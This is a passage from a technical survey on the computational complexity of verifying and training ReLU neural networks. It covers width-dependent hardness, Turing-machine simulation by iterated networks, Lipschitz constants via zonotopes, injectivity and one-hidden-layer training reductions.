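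The reductions to a single input all depend on exact arithmetic in this way, because the input must encode the whole solution. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion values. At a million evaluations per second, a program could test a one-input network on all of them in 72 minutes, regardless of its depth. The clique reduction in the previous section is less sensitive to precision, because each input only has to identify one vertex.

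### Which widths are hard

| Width | Encoded inputs only | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Width 3 leaves no neuron for the fractal error. Using the error as the starting value of p would save a neuron, but it gives wrong results for some inputs on the ramps. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* conjectures that width 2 is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) also lists width 2 as an open problem.

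The width-4 network has a single input, so verification is para-NP-hard even for the combined parameter d + w. The FPT and XP algorithms from the earlier sections therefore need their bound on depth, unless P = NP.

At width 4, it is less clear how fast the running time must grow with depth. Trying all activation patterns means solving 2^(4(ℓ−1)) linear programs. The reduction produces a network whose number of layers is proportional to cn. By the sparsification lemma, we may assume that c is proportional to n, so ℓ is proportional to n². The ETH therefore rules out a running time of 2^o(√ℓ) · poly(N), but this reduction does not rule out one of 2^O(√ℓ) · poly(N).

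### Applying the same block repeatedly

Some systems repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its next input. A neural network that controls a vehicle does this together with a model of the vehicle, so verification has to cover many time steps. Bournez and colleagues study repeated application of a ReLU network of width 4 that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given box reaches a given target box within T applications.

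They show that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The four numbers have the following roles:

- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position, as base-4 digits 1 and 3.
- x₂ holds the machine's internal state, followed by the tape to the right.
- x₃ is working space.
- x₄ records whether an invalid digit has appeared.

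Moving along the tape transfers a digit from one number to the other. If the machine moves right across a 3, for example, x₁ becomes (x₁ + 3)/4, and the right part of the tape changes from r to 4r − 3. Every machine step takes the same number of applications of the network.

The formula-evaluating network could check all n digits at the start, but that is impossible here because the number of digits the machine will visit depends on how long it runs. A continuous function also cannot first convert all starting points into valid encodings. Gaps separate the valid encodings, so a continuous function that sends every point of a box to a valid encoding must send them all to the same one.

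The network therefore checks each digit just before using it. It computes an error that is 0 if the digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise, and replaces x₄ with the larger of x₄ and this error. For x₁ = 1/3, whose base-4 digits are all 1, the error is always 0. For x₁ = 1/8, whose first digit is 0, the error is 1/2, and x₄ stays at or above 1/2 from then on. The target box requires x₄ = 0, so this starting point cannot reach it.

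The complexity depends on how the instance specifies the time bound T. If T is in unary, written as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete. If T is in binary, it is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. A bound of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 binary digits, so the same instance size allows exponentially more applications. Without a time bound, the problem is RE-complete and therefore undecidable, so no algorithm solves it.

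With a binary bound and a fixed starting point, the problem for Turing machines is only EXPTIME-complete, since an algorithm can run the machine for T steps. Leaving the starting point free makes the problem NEXP-complete, because the starting point can then encode a tape of exponential length. Either way, the lower bound for binary T does not depend on assuming P ≠ NP, because NEXP provably contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms.

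A small neuron count also stops helping when the network is applied repeatedly. A universal Turing machine can run any program stored on its tape, so the construction yields one fixed network that can simulate any computation. Its width, depth and neuron count are constants, and a single application is easy to verify, but no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether repeated application eventually reaches the target.

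The simulation has to be exact. Removing a digit multiplies a number by 4, so a small error ε grows to about 4^k · ε after k such steps, and no fixed precision is enough for an unlimited number of steps. Preventing this growth may avoid the hardness. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the problem with a time bound becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, a property that some training methods enforce.

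### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU instead of ReLU. Verifying these networks exactly involves equations with exponential functions, and whether algorithms can solve these equations in general depends on unproven conjectures. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The answer must be yes if some output lies within δ of the target region, and no if all outputs are more than 2δ away. The problem excludes instances between these cases, which makes it a promise problem.

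With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete at width 6. The proof uses smooth neurons to approximate a width-4 ReLU network. An activation function is almost linear near a point where its slope is nonzero, so a neuron can pass on a number nearly unchanged. For example, tanh(0.01z)/0.01 is about 0.99997 at z = 1. Four neurons pass on the four stored numbers in this way, and two more approximate the ReLU.

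The result holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, has a continuous nonzero derivative near some point, and satisfies mild conditions on how easily a computer can evaluate it. It also holds for repeated application when T is written in unary. When T is written in binary, the proof would need far more precision than an exponential-time algorithm can handle, and the complexity is open.

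## Lipschitz constants, zonotope containment and injectivity

Deciding positivity for networks with one hidden layer is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another. The same geometry describes a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the network can amplify a small change in its input. The network's depth and the convexity of its function determine how much a low input dimension d helps in computing this constant. Depth also determines whether a low d helps in checking that a network is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs.

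### From networks to zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points we get by scaling each vector in a fixed list by a number between 0 and 1 and adding the results. The vectors are called generators. With the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first alone gives the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Sliding this segment up by one unit sweeps out the unit square, and sliding the square along (1, 1) sweeps out a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1).

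The matching network has one neuron per generator:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The network f computes the support function of the hexagon, which gives, for each direction x, the largest value of x · z over all points z of the hexagon. To find this value, we include each generator g for which x · g is positive and leave out the rest, so each generator contributes max(0, x · g). For example, in the direction (3, −1) the maximum is at the corner (2, 1), and its value, 3 · 2 − 1 · 1 = 5, equals the output f(3, −1) = 3 + 0 + 2. The corner (2, 1) is also the gradient of f around that input, and each of the network's six linear regions corresponds to one corner in this way.

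Networks with negative output weights correspond to two zonotopes. A positive factor can move inside the ReLU, since 3 · max(0, z) = max(0, 3z), so we may assume that every output weight is 1 or −1. In a network without biases, the neurons with output weight 1 define a zonotope Z⁺ and those with output weight −1 define a zonotope Z⁻. The output is the support function of Z⁺ minus that of Z⁻. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) use this in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* to show that the output is positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, its support function never exceeds that of Z⁻, so the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the output is positive at the hyperplane's normal vector pointing toward the point's side.

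Let Z⁻ be the hexagon. It contains the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂) − f(x₁, x₂) is never positive. The segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the hexagon through the edge between (1, 0) and (2, 1). The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to that edge, and at (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) the difference 2 · max(0, x₁) − f(x₁, x₂) equals 2 − 1 = 1.

Zonotope containment has applications in robotics and control. Kulmburg and Althoff proved that it is coNP-complete in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, and gave exact algorithms that run in polynomial time if the dimension or either zonotope's number of generators is constant. The homogenized clique network has no biases, so the equivalence turns it into a pair of zonotopes. For the six-vertex graph, the question becomes whether a zonotope with 26 generators lies inside one with 15, in four dimensions. Froese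 and colleagues conclude that non-containment is W[1]-hard in the dimension d, so containment is coW[1]-hard.

The obvious algorithm lists the corners of the inner zonotope and uses a linear program to check whether each lies in the outer one. With w generators in d dimensions there are at most

2 · (C(w−1, 0) + C(w−1, 1) + … + C(w−1, d−1))

corners, which is 6 for the hexagon and 2,452 for 50 generators in three dimensions. For fixed d this grows like w^(d−1). The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) rules out a running time of f(d) · N^o(d), so the exponent of this method is optimal up to a constant factor.

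### The steepest slope of a network

The L_p norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values raised to the power p. For p = 2 this is the ordinary length, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value of any entry. The L_p-Lipschitz constant of a one-output network F is the smallest number L such that

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖_p for all inputs x and y.

On a linear region with gradient a, the output changes by at most ‖a‖_p′ per unit of ℓ_p distance. Here p′ is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so 2 is its own dual, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. A straight line between two inputs may cross many regions, but the output's average slope along the line cannot exceed its steepest slope there. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ‖a‖_p′ over all regions.

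For the hexagon network, the gradients are the six corners, and (2, 2) has the largest norm for every p. The L_1 constant is its largest entry, 2. The L_2 constant is its length, about 2.83, and the L_∞ constant is the sum of its entries, 4. So if the output is 1 at some input, changing each coordinate by less than 0.25 cannot bring the output down to 0.

Region enumeration finds the Lipschitz constant in w^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) time. To show that the exponent has to grow with d, Froese and colleagues modify the clique network with q colours, whose output is a sum of T = q + C(q, 2) terms. They add an input y that shifts every other input by T · y. In the six-vertex example, T is 6 and the clique has the numbers 2, 8 and 13. At the point whose coordinates are 1/16 below these numbers, all six terms are on the rising side of their spikes. Increasing y then raises each term at the rate 8T. A vertex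 spike has slope 8 and its input moves at rate T, while an edge spike has slope 4 and the sum of its two inputs moves at rate 2T. The total slope in y is therefore 8T², or 288.

If the graph has no clique, every input makes at least one term zero. Each of the other terms contributes at most 8(T + 1) to the norm of the gradient, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 8(T − 1)(T + 1), which is 280 for T = 6. Computing the constant exactly is therefore W[1]-hard in d for networks with one hidden layer and every p ≥ 1, including p = ∞. With ℓ layers, it is W[ℓ−1]-hard.

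The values 288 and 280 differ by less than 3%, and the gap narrows for larger graphs, so this proof does not rule out good approximations. With two hidden layers, even a rough approximation is hard. The networks from the earlier proof about nonzero functions have a Lipschitz constant of 0 exactly when they compute the zero function, so approximation within any multiplicative factor is W[ℓ−2]-hard in d for ℓ ≥ 3 layers. (The paper's abstract says W[ℓ−1], one level more than the proof gives.)

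Computing the Lipschitz constant is hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unbounded. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) builds such networks from the function max(0, 2x) − 2 · max(0, 2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times gives 2^n linear pieces, so one input can distinguish all truth assignments of n variables. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of these networks within a factor below 22/21. The digit-extracting networks of Froese and colleagues give a stronger result that rules out approximation within any multiplicative factor.

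### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Such a network computes a convex function, which makes some problems much easier. For example, a linear program can minimise the output over a polyhedron by replacing each equation y = max(0, z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. A larger y can never lower the output, so the minimum stays the same. Verifying that the output never falls below a threshold therefore takes polynomial time.

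For Lipschitz constants, the benefit of convexity depends on the norm.

| Constant | General networks, one hidden layer | Input-convex networks |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | W[1]-hard in d | polynomial time at any depth |
| L_∞ | W[1]-hard in d | 2^d · poly(N) time at any depth |
| L_p, rational p with 1 < p < ∞ | W[1]-hard in d | W[1]-hard in d, already with one hidden layer |

Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network. A convex function of one variable is steepest far from the origin in one of the two directions, where the biases no longer affect the slope. The same holds with more inputs, so we can delete the biases and look for the longest vector in the convex hull of the gradients.

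With one hidden layer, this convex hull is a zonotope. In deeper networks it is a polytope that can have too many corners to list. Hertrich and Loho showed in 2024 that it is nevertheless the projection of a higher-dimensional polytope with only polynomially many inequalities. Such a description is called an extended formulation, and a linear program can optimise over it directly. Froese and colleagues use it as follows:

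- The L_1 constant is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Maximising and minimising each coordinate takes 2d linear programs.
- The L_∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute values. For each of the 2^d ways to choose the signs, one linear program maximises the signed sum.

With ten inputs, this means solving 20 linear programs for L_1 and 1,024 for L_∞. The method does not extend to the L_p norms with 1 < p < ∞, because their unit balls are curved and so cannot be described by a finite set of linear functions.

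### Why the L_2 constant stays hard

For an input-convex network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the L_2 constant is the length of the longest vector we can get by adding some of the neurons' weight vectors. The earlier clique reduction does not apply to computing this constant, because it relies on spikes, and a convex function cannot rise and then fall. In 2025, it was still open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d.

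Three papers answered this question in August 2026. *ℓ_p-Norm Maximization over Zonotopes Is W[1]-Hard* (Cao, Qi and Wang) and *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das and colleagues) proved W[1]-hardness for every fixed rational p between 1 and ∞. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) proved it for p = 2.

The proof by Das and colleagues again starts from Multicolored Clique. The greatest length of a vector in a zonotope equals the maximum of its support function over unit vectors u, so u can encode the choice of vertices. Each colour gets two coordinates of u, and each vertex of that colour gets a rational point on the unit circle, such as (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) or (−4/5, 3/5). These points and their negatives are the corners of a polygon, which is a zonotope up to a shift because it is symmetric about its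 centre. On the unit circle, the polygon's support function reaches 1 only at the corners. The sum of suitably scaled polygons, one per colour, reaches its maximum only if u selects a vertex of every colour.

For each pair of colours, a further zonotope adds a small amount to the total when the two selected vertices are adjacent. Its generators are found by solving a linear program. This program has a solution because a zonotope can approximate a ball, whose support function is the same for all vectors of equal length, and small adjustments can then raise the value at any chosen vectors. The total reaches its maximum possible value exactly when the graph has a clique with all q colours. The construction has dimension 2q, so the ETH again rules out a running time of f(d) · N^o(d).

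For other values of p, the proof replaces each coordinate t with the two coordinates 1 + εt and 1 − εt, where ε is small. Since

|1 + εt|^p + |1 − εt|^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)ε²t²,

maximising the L_p norm then amounts to maximising the ordinary length. At p = 1 the factor p(p − 1) is zero and the argument fails, as it must if FPT and W[1] differ, because maximising the L_1 norm over a zonotope is FPT.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use 11k + 1 dimensions to encode the problem of finding a k-vertex pattern in a larger graph. Their lower bound is slightly weaker, ruling out N^o(d/log d) time instead of N^o(d). However, it holds even when the first-layer weights are sparse integers, with at most nine nonzero weights per neuron.

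Das and colleagues report that language models found the first versions of their reductions in May 2026, from fairly basic prompts. The generated proofs had gaps and were hard to follow, and Das and colleagues spent the following months working out the geometry behind them. In July, a pipeline of AI agents produced a proof for p = 2. The proofs differ in their details, so an undetected error in the main result is unlikely.

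Knauer, König and Werner had earlier found the same divide for polytopes described by inequalities. In *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (2013), they gave an FPT algorithm for the L_1 norm and proved W[1]-hardness for the L_p norm for every integer p ≥ 2. Their hardness proof does not carry over to zonotopes, because describing a zonotope by inequalities can take exponentially more space than listing its generators.

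### Approximation when d is small

The constants that are hard to compute exactly are easier to approximate. The support function of a zonotope in a direction u is a sum over the generators, so an algorithm can evaluate it in many directions and keep the best value. For p = 2, a direction that is off by a small angle θ still gives at least about 1 − θ²/2 of the maximum. Directions spaced √ε apart therefore give a relative error of about ε, which takes on the order of ε^(−(d−1)/2) directions for fixed d.

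Froese and colleagues compare three schemes with a guaranteed relative error of ε. The first is Vladimir Shenmaier's 2018 sampling method. The second, by Froese and colleagues themselves, replaces the zonotope with a similar one that has only about d · log d/ε² generators, then lists its vertices. Both are randomised and work for any norm. The third, by Cao and colleagues, is deterministic. In the table, c is a constant, and the last column omits factors that do not depend on ε.

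| Scheme | Running time | For d = 5, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Shenmaier | (1 + 2/ε)^d · poly(d, w) | 3 × 10^11 |
| Froese and colleagues | (c · d · log d/ε²)^(d−1) · poly(d) + poly(w) | 10^16 |
| Cao and colleagues | f(d) · ε^(−(d−1)/2) · poly(N, log(1/ε)) | 10^4 |

All three are FPT in d for any fixed ε. Froese and colleagues concede that their bound is worse than Shenmaier's but suggest that their method might be faster in practice.

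In each scheme, the factor by which extra precision increases the running time grows with d. Under the third bound, one more decimal digit multiplies the running time by about 100 for d = 5 and by 10^10 for d = 21. Some such growth is unavoidable under standard complexity assumptions. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic scheme runs in time g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε) unless FPT = W[1], and Cao and colleagues rule out a dependence of (1/ε)^o(d) under the ETH.

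### Injectivity of a single layer

Generative modelling and inverse problems sometimes require recovering a network's input from its output, which is possible only if the network is injective. Whether a single layer of w ReLU neurons with d inputs is injective does not depend on its biases, so we can set them to zero. Puthawala and colleagues showed in 2022 that the layer is injective exactly when, in every cell of the hyperplane arrangement, the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d dimensions. If they do not, the input can move in some direction without changing any active neuron's output.

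The four neurons max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂) form an injective layer, because two neurons with linearly independent weight vectors are active in each quadrant. Without the last neuron, all inputs (1, x₂) with x₂ < 0 give the same output.

Checking every cell takes about w^d linear programs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella reduced this to (d+1)^d · poly(N) time, which makes the problem FPT in d. Their algorithm searches for a bad point, where the active weight vectors span fewer than d dimensions. It keeps a list of independent neurons that it assumes to be active, and proceeds as follows:

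1. If the listed weight vectors span all d dimensions, there is no bad point here, and the algorithm abandons this branch.
2. Otherwise, a linear program looks for a point where the listed neurons are active and every neuron outside their span is inactive. Any such point is bad.
3. If there is none, at least one neuron outside the span is active at every remaining point. By Helly's theorem, a classical result on intersections of convex sets, some d + 1 of these neurons are enough to guarantee this. The algorithm tries adding each of them to the list.

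Each addition raises the dimension of the span by one, so the search is at most d levels deep, with at most d + 1 branches at each step. For five inputs, (d+1)^d is 7,776 regardless of the number of neurons w, whereas w^d would be 10^15 with 1,000 neurons.

When d is part of the input, deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each neuron has at most two nonzero weights. The reduction starts from a directed graph and assigns a number xᵢ to each vertex i, with one of these numbers fixed at zero. Each arc from i to j becomes the neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). A neuron is active when its arc leads to a smaller number, and the weight vectors of the active neurons span all dimensions exactly when their arcs connect the whole graph. Under the ETH, this reduction rules out a running time of 2^o(d) · poly(N). It is open whether an algorithm can improve on (d+1)^d, or roughly 2^(d ·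 log d).

### Injectivity of deeper networks

The algorithm for a single layer does not extend to a whole network. A network is injective if every layer is, but it can also be injective when a later layer is not, because that layer only has to distinguish the points that the earlier layers can produce. In 2024, Froese, Grillo and Skutella left open the complexity of deciding injectivity for one hidden layer followed by an output layer.

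With two or more hidden layers, the problem is probably no longer FPT in d. Froese and colleagues take a network that computes a function f and ask whether f is positive anywhere. They add an input t and build a network that outputs x unchanged, together with the number

t − 2 · max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, this number increases strictly with t, so the outputs determine both x and t. If f(x) > 0, it rises until t = 0, falls until t = f(x), and then rises again. When f(x) = 1, for example, t = −1 and t = 1 both give −1. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive.

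The construction adds one input and one hidden layer. Deciding injectivity for networks with ℓ ≥ 3 layers is therefore coW[ℓ−2]-hard in d, and no algorithm can decide it in f(d) · N^o(d) time if the ETH holds.

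## Training one hidden layer: input dimension and number of neurons

The problems so far all start from a network with known weights, but in training the weights are unknown. A hidden neuron with weights w and bias b switches between active and inactive at a data point x when w · x + b = 0. For a fixed x, this equation describes a hyperplane in the space of possible values of w and b, so each data point defines a hyperplane, as each neuron does in region enumeration. The hyperplanes of m data points divide the space into cells, and within each cell the neuron is active at the same data points.

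### Guessing how each neuron splits the data

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, turned this idea into an algorithm that finds the best possible weights for a network with one hidden layer and one output. As before, we may assume that every output weight is 1 or −1. The algorithm tries all combinations of two guesses for each neuron j:

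- the sign aⱼ of its output weight
- the split of the data into points where the neuron is active and points where it is not, among all splits that a hyperplane can produce

Once the guesses are fixed, the network's output at each data point is an affine function of the unknown weights. The algorithm then minimises

Σᵢ loss( Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ · xᵢ + bⱼ), yᵢ ),

where the inner sum runs over the neurons that are active at xᵢ. The constraints are wⱼ · xᵢ + bⱼ ≥ 0 where neuron j is active and wⱼ · xᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 0 where it is not. For a convex loss such as the squared error, this is a convex problem with k(d+1) unknowns and km inequalities, which takes polynomial time. The best solution over all guesses is the global optimum. (The pseudocode in the original paper applies the loss to each neuron separately, which is a slip. The loss has to apply to the summed output.)

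Hyperplanes can split m points in d dimensions in at most

2 · (C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d))

ways, which grows like m^d for fixed d. The four corners of the unit square, for example, have 14 splits. Only the two splits that separate one diagonal from the other are impossible. The first section's training example had label 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and label 1 at the other two corners. With k = 2 there are 4 · 14² = 784 guesses. In one of them, both signs are positive, the first neuron is active only at (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1). The convex problem for this guess has an optimum of zero, which max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) attains.

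The total running time is 2^k · m^(dk) · poly(N). For 100 data points in the plane, at 1,000 convex problems per second, it grows as follows.

| Neurons k | Convex problems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,804 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | about 3.9 × 10^8 | 4.5 days |
| 3 | about 7.8 × 10^12 | 246 years |

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, found a gap in the original proof, which bounds the number of splits by 2 · C(m, d). This bound is slightly too low. For three points in three dimensions it gives 2, although planes can produce all 8 splits. The proof also gives no method for listing the splits. Brand and colleagues supply one that works even if the points are not in general position. For each split, a linear program finds a separating hyperplane with the largest margin, and d + 2 of its constraints are enough to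 determine that hyperplane. To list the splits, the algorithm goes through all m^O(d) selections of constraints, solves a small system of equations for each, and records the resulting split. With this repair, the exponent is O(dk). The same paper extends the method to some deeper networks.

Nobody published an implementation for eight years, as He, Miao and Little (2025) point out in *Deep-ICE*. Their program minimises the number of misclassified points in time that grows like m^(dk+1). They focus on maxout networks, which output the largest of k weighted sums instead of a sum of ReLUs. On a graphics processor, the program searched about 1.2 × 10^11 configurations within minutes. Each further neuron still multiplies the running time by about m^d, so faster hardware makes it feasible to train only a few more neurons.

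The algorithm of Arora and colleagues needs a convex loss. Concave losses, such as the square root of the absolute error, reduce the influence of outliers but make the subproblems non-convex. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) handles these losses by dividing each subproblem's feasible region according to whether the prediction at each data point is too high or too low. The total loss is concave on each piece, so its minimum there lies at a corner. Checking all the corners takes (mk)^O(dk) · poly(N) time, so training with a concave loss also takes polynomial time when d and k are constant.

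### Is the number of neurons needed in the exponent?

Arora and colleagues asked whether the dependence on k could be polynomial when the input dimension is constant. Froese and Hertrich separate two versions of the question:

- Is there an algorithm with running time (mk)^f(d) · poly(N)? It would be polynomial in both the number of data points and the number of neurons for every constant d.
- Is there an algorithm with running time g(k, d) · m^f(d) · poly(N)? This would make training fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k for every constant d.

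They proved that training is NP-hard for d = 2, even with zero target error, so the answer to the first version is no unless P = NP. In their proof, training the network requires choosing the directions of straight ridges in the plane, and these directions encode the solution to a logical formula.

### Levees

The ridges have flat tops, and Froese and Hertrich call them levees. With t = x₂ − s · x₁, the levee with slope s is

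max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2).

The function is 1 where t lies between −1 and 1, falls to 0 on both sides, and stays at 0 where |t| is 2 or more. Four neurons produce this function, which bends along four parallel lines of slope s, called breaklines.

The proof restricts the slope with a selection gadget, a set of 29 + 2r data points. A function with four breaklines can fit these points only if it is a levee with one of r chosen slopes.

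Most of the points lie on three vertical lines close together, at x₁ = −ε, 0 and ε. On each line, nine points have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 from bottom to top. A function that fits them must start to climb, level off at the top, start to fall and level off again. This takes four bends on each line, the most that four breaklines can provide. The function is therefore exactly 0 on either side of the levee and exactly 1 on top. Four extra points on the middle line fix the positions of the two ramps, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2.

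The points on the outer lines keep the breaklines from crossing between those lines, so each ramp is a single affine piece in that region. It therefore rises from 0 to 1 over the same vertical distance on all three lines, which means the two breaklines bordering it must be parallel.

The two ramps could still have different slopes, or a slope that is not on the list. For each pair of neighbouring slopes, two more points with label 0 rule out both cases. Between slopes 0 and 1, these points are (4, 2) and (−4, −2). At x₁ = 4, the levee with slope 0 covers heights from −2 to 2, and the levee with slope 1 covers heights from 2 to 6, so both are 0 at (4, 2). A levee with slope 1/2 would cover heights from 0 to 4 and have the value 1 at (4, 2). If the ramps spread apart to the right, the levee covers (4, 2), and if they spread apart to the left, it covers (−4, −2).

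The same plane can hold several gadgets if their centres are far enough apart on the x₂-axis. If the network has exactly four neurons per gadget, it can fit all their points only by computing a sum of levees, one per gadget. The slopes of these levees can vary independently.

### Matching clauses with variables

The reduction starts from Positive One-in-Three 3-SAT. Each clause consists of three variables without negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable true in every clause. For a formula with c clauses and n variables, the proof places c clause gadgets on the upper half of the x₂-axis and n variable gadgets on the lower half. A clause gadget allows three slopes between −1 and 0, one for each choice of the true variable. A variable gadget allows the slopes −1 for true and 1 for false.

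For each variable in a clause, one more data point links the two. It has label 1 and lies where the centre line of the clause's levee for that variable crosses the centre line of the variable's levee for "false". No other possible levee reaches this point, so the network outputs 1 there only if it contains exactly one of these two levees. The variable must therefore be true if the clause selects it and false if the clause selects another variable.

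If the formula has a single clause with the variables v₁, v₂ and v₃, the clause gadget is centred at (0, 22) and the variable gadgets at (0, −22), (0, −44) and (0, −66).

| Variable | Clause levee that selects it | Levee for "false" | Data point with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ = 22 − x₁ | x₂ = x₁ − 22 | (22, 0) |
| v₂ | x₂ = 22 − x₁/2 | x₂ = x₁ − 44 | (44, 0) |
| v₃ | x₂ = 22 | x₂ = x₁ − 66 | (88, 22) |

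If only v₂ is true, the clause levee has slope −1/2 and passes through (44, 0). The levees for v₁ and v₃ have slope 1 and pass through (22, 0) and (88, 22). The output is 1 at all three points. If v₁ were true as well, its levee would have slope −1 and miss (22, 0), where the output would be 0. If all three variables were false, two levees would cross at the point that the clause selects, where the output would be 2.

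The instance has 137 data points and 16 neurons. In general, k = 4(c + n) neurons can fit the data exactly if and only if the formula has a solution of the required kind. Adding zero coordinates extends the result to every constant d ≥ 2, so training is para-NP-hard in d. Because k is proportional to the size of the formula, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also rules out a running time of 2^o(k) · poly(N) for two-dimensional data.

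The second version of the question remains open. The levee reduction cannot answer it, because k grows with the formula. Its instances also have fewer than ten data points per neuron, so m^(2k) is 2^O(k log k) on them, which the definition of FPT allows. Froese and Hertrich list the case d = 2 as an open problem, and no later work appears to have solved it. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) still cites their theorem as the result for constant dimension.

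### One neuron and many inputs

If k is constant and d is not, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues takes m^O(d) · poly(N) time. Whether d has to be in the exponent depends on the number of neurons and on the target error.

Training a single neuron is easy when the target error is zero, as Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) note in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. If the labels are nonnegative, the output weight can be 1. Each point with a positive label y requires w · x + b = y, and each point with label 0 requires w · x + b ≤ 0. We can use one linear program to check whether any w and b satisfy these conditions. If the labels are nonpositive, we negate them and use the output weight −1. If the labels have both signs, a single neuron cannot fit them.

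Training the same neuron is hard when the target error is positive. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier prove this by a reduction from Multicolored Clique with q colours. The reduction uses d = 2q coordinates, two for each colour. Each vertex becomes a data point with label 1 that lies on the unit circle in its colour's two coordinates and is zero in all others. For each pair of vertices that have the same colour or are not adjacent, the reduction adds many copies of the midpoint between their data points, all with label 0. The target error is |V| − q, where |V| is the number of vertices.

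If the graph has a clique with all q colours, some neuron outputs 1 at the clique's points and 0 at all other data points. Such a neuron exists because, given finitely many points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, and a single weight vector can combine these separations for all colours. The only errors are then at the |V| − q vertices outside the clique.

Conversely, a neuron that meets the target must have a clearly positive output on at least q vertices. If two of these vertices were incompatible, the output at their midpoint would also be clearly positive, because w · x + b at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two vertices. The many copies of the midpoint would then push the error above the target. So these vertices form a clique with all q colours.

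For the six-vertex graph from the section on shallow networks, this gives six vertex points in six dimensions and a target error of 3. There are eight incompatible pairs, of which three share a colour and five are not adjacent. If the loss is the absolute error, 25 copies of each midpoint are enough, for a total of 206 data points.

Training one neuron is therefore W[1]-hard in d, and under the ETH no algorithm solves it in time f(d) · m^o(d). This holds whether the loss is the absolute error raised to any fixed power or the number of points the neuron does not fit exactly, even if every data point has at most four nonzero coordinates and every label is 0 or 1. Without the ReLU, minimising the squared error would be ordinary linear regression, which takes polynomial time. Goel and colleagues also show that approximating a single neuron's smallest squared error is NP-hard, even within a factor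 that grows with the size of the data.

Minimising the largest error on any data point is easier. For this error to be at most γ, the neuron's weighted sum must lie between y − γ and y + γ at every point with a label y above γ. At a point with a label between 0 and γ, only the upper limit matters, because an inactive neuron outputs 0, which is within γ of the label. The set of labels above γ changes only when γ passes a label, so a binary search over the labels finds the optimum with O(log m) linear programs.

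### Zero error with several neurons

Goel and colleagues proved that fitting data exactly is NP-hard for every constant number of neurons k ≥ 2, but their reduction uses many input dimensions. Froese and Hertrich show that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d for k = 4, by a reduction from 2-Hyperplane Separability. In that problem, the input is two finite point sets P and Q, and the task is to find two hyperplanes such that every line segment between a point of P and a point of Q crosses at least one of them.

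The points of Q get the label 1 and those of P the label 0. On each segment between them, the reduction adds a point with label 1 close to the end in Q and a point with label 0 close to the end in P. If suitable hyperplanes exist, two neurons can form a steep step up at one of them, and two more a step down at the other. This network fits all the points. (It relies on an extra property of the separability instances, which keeps all of Q in one region and P in the two neighbouring ones.)

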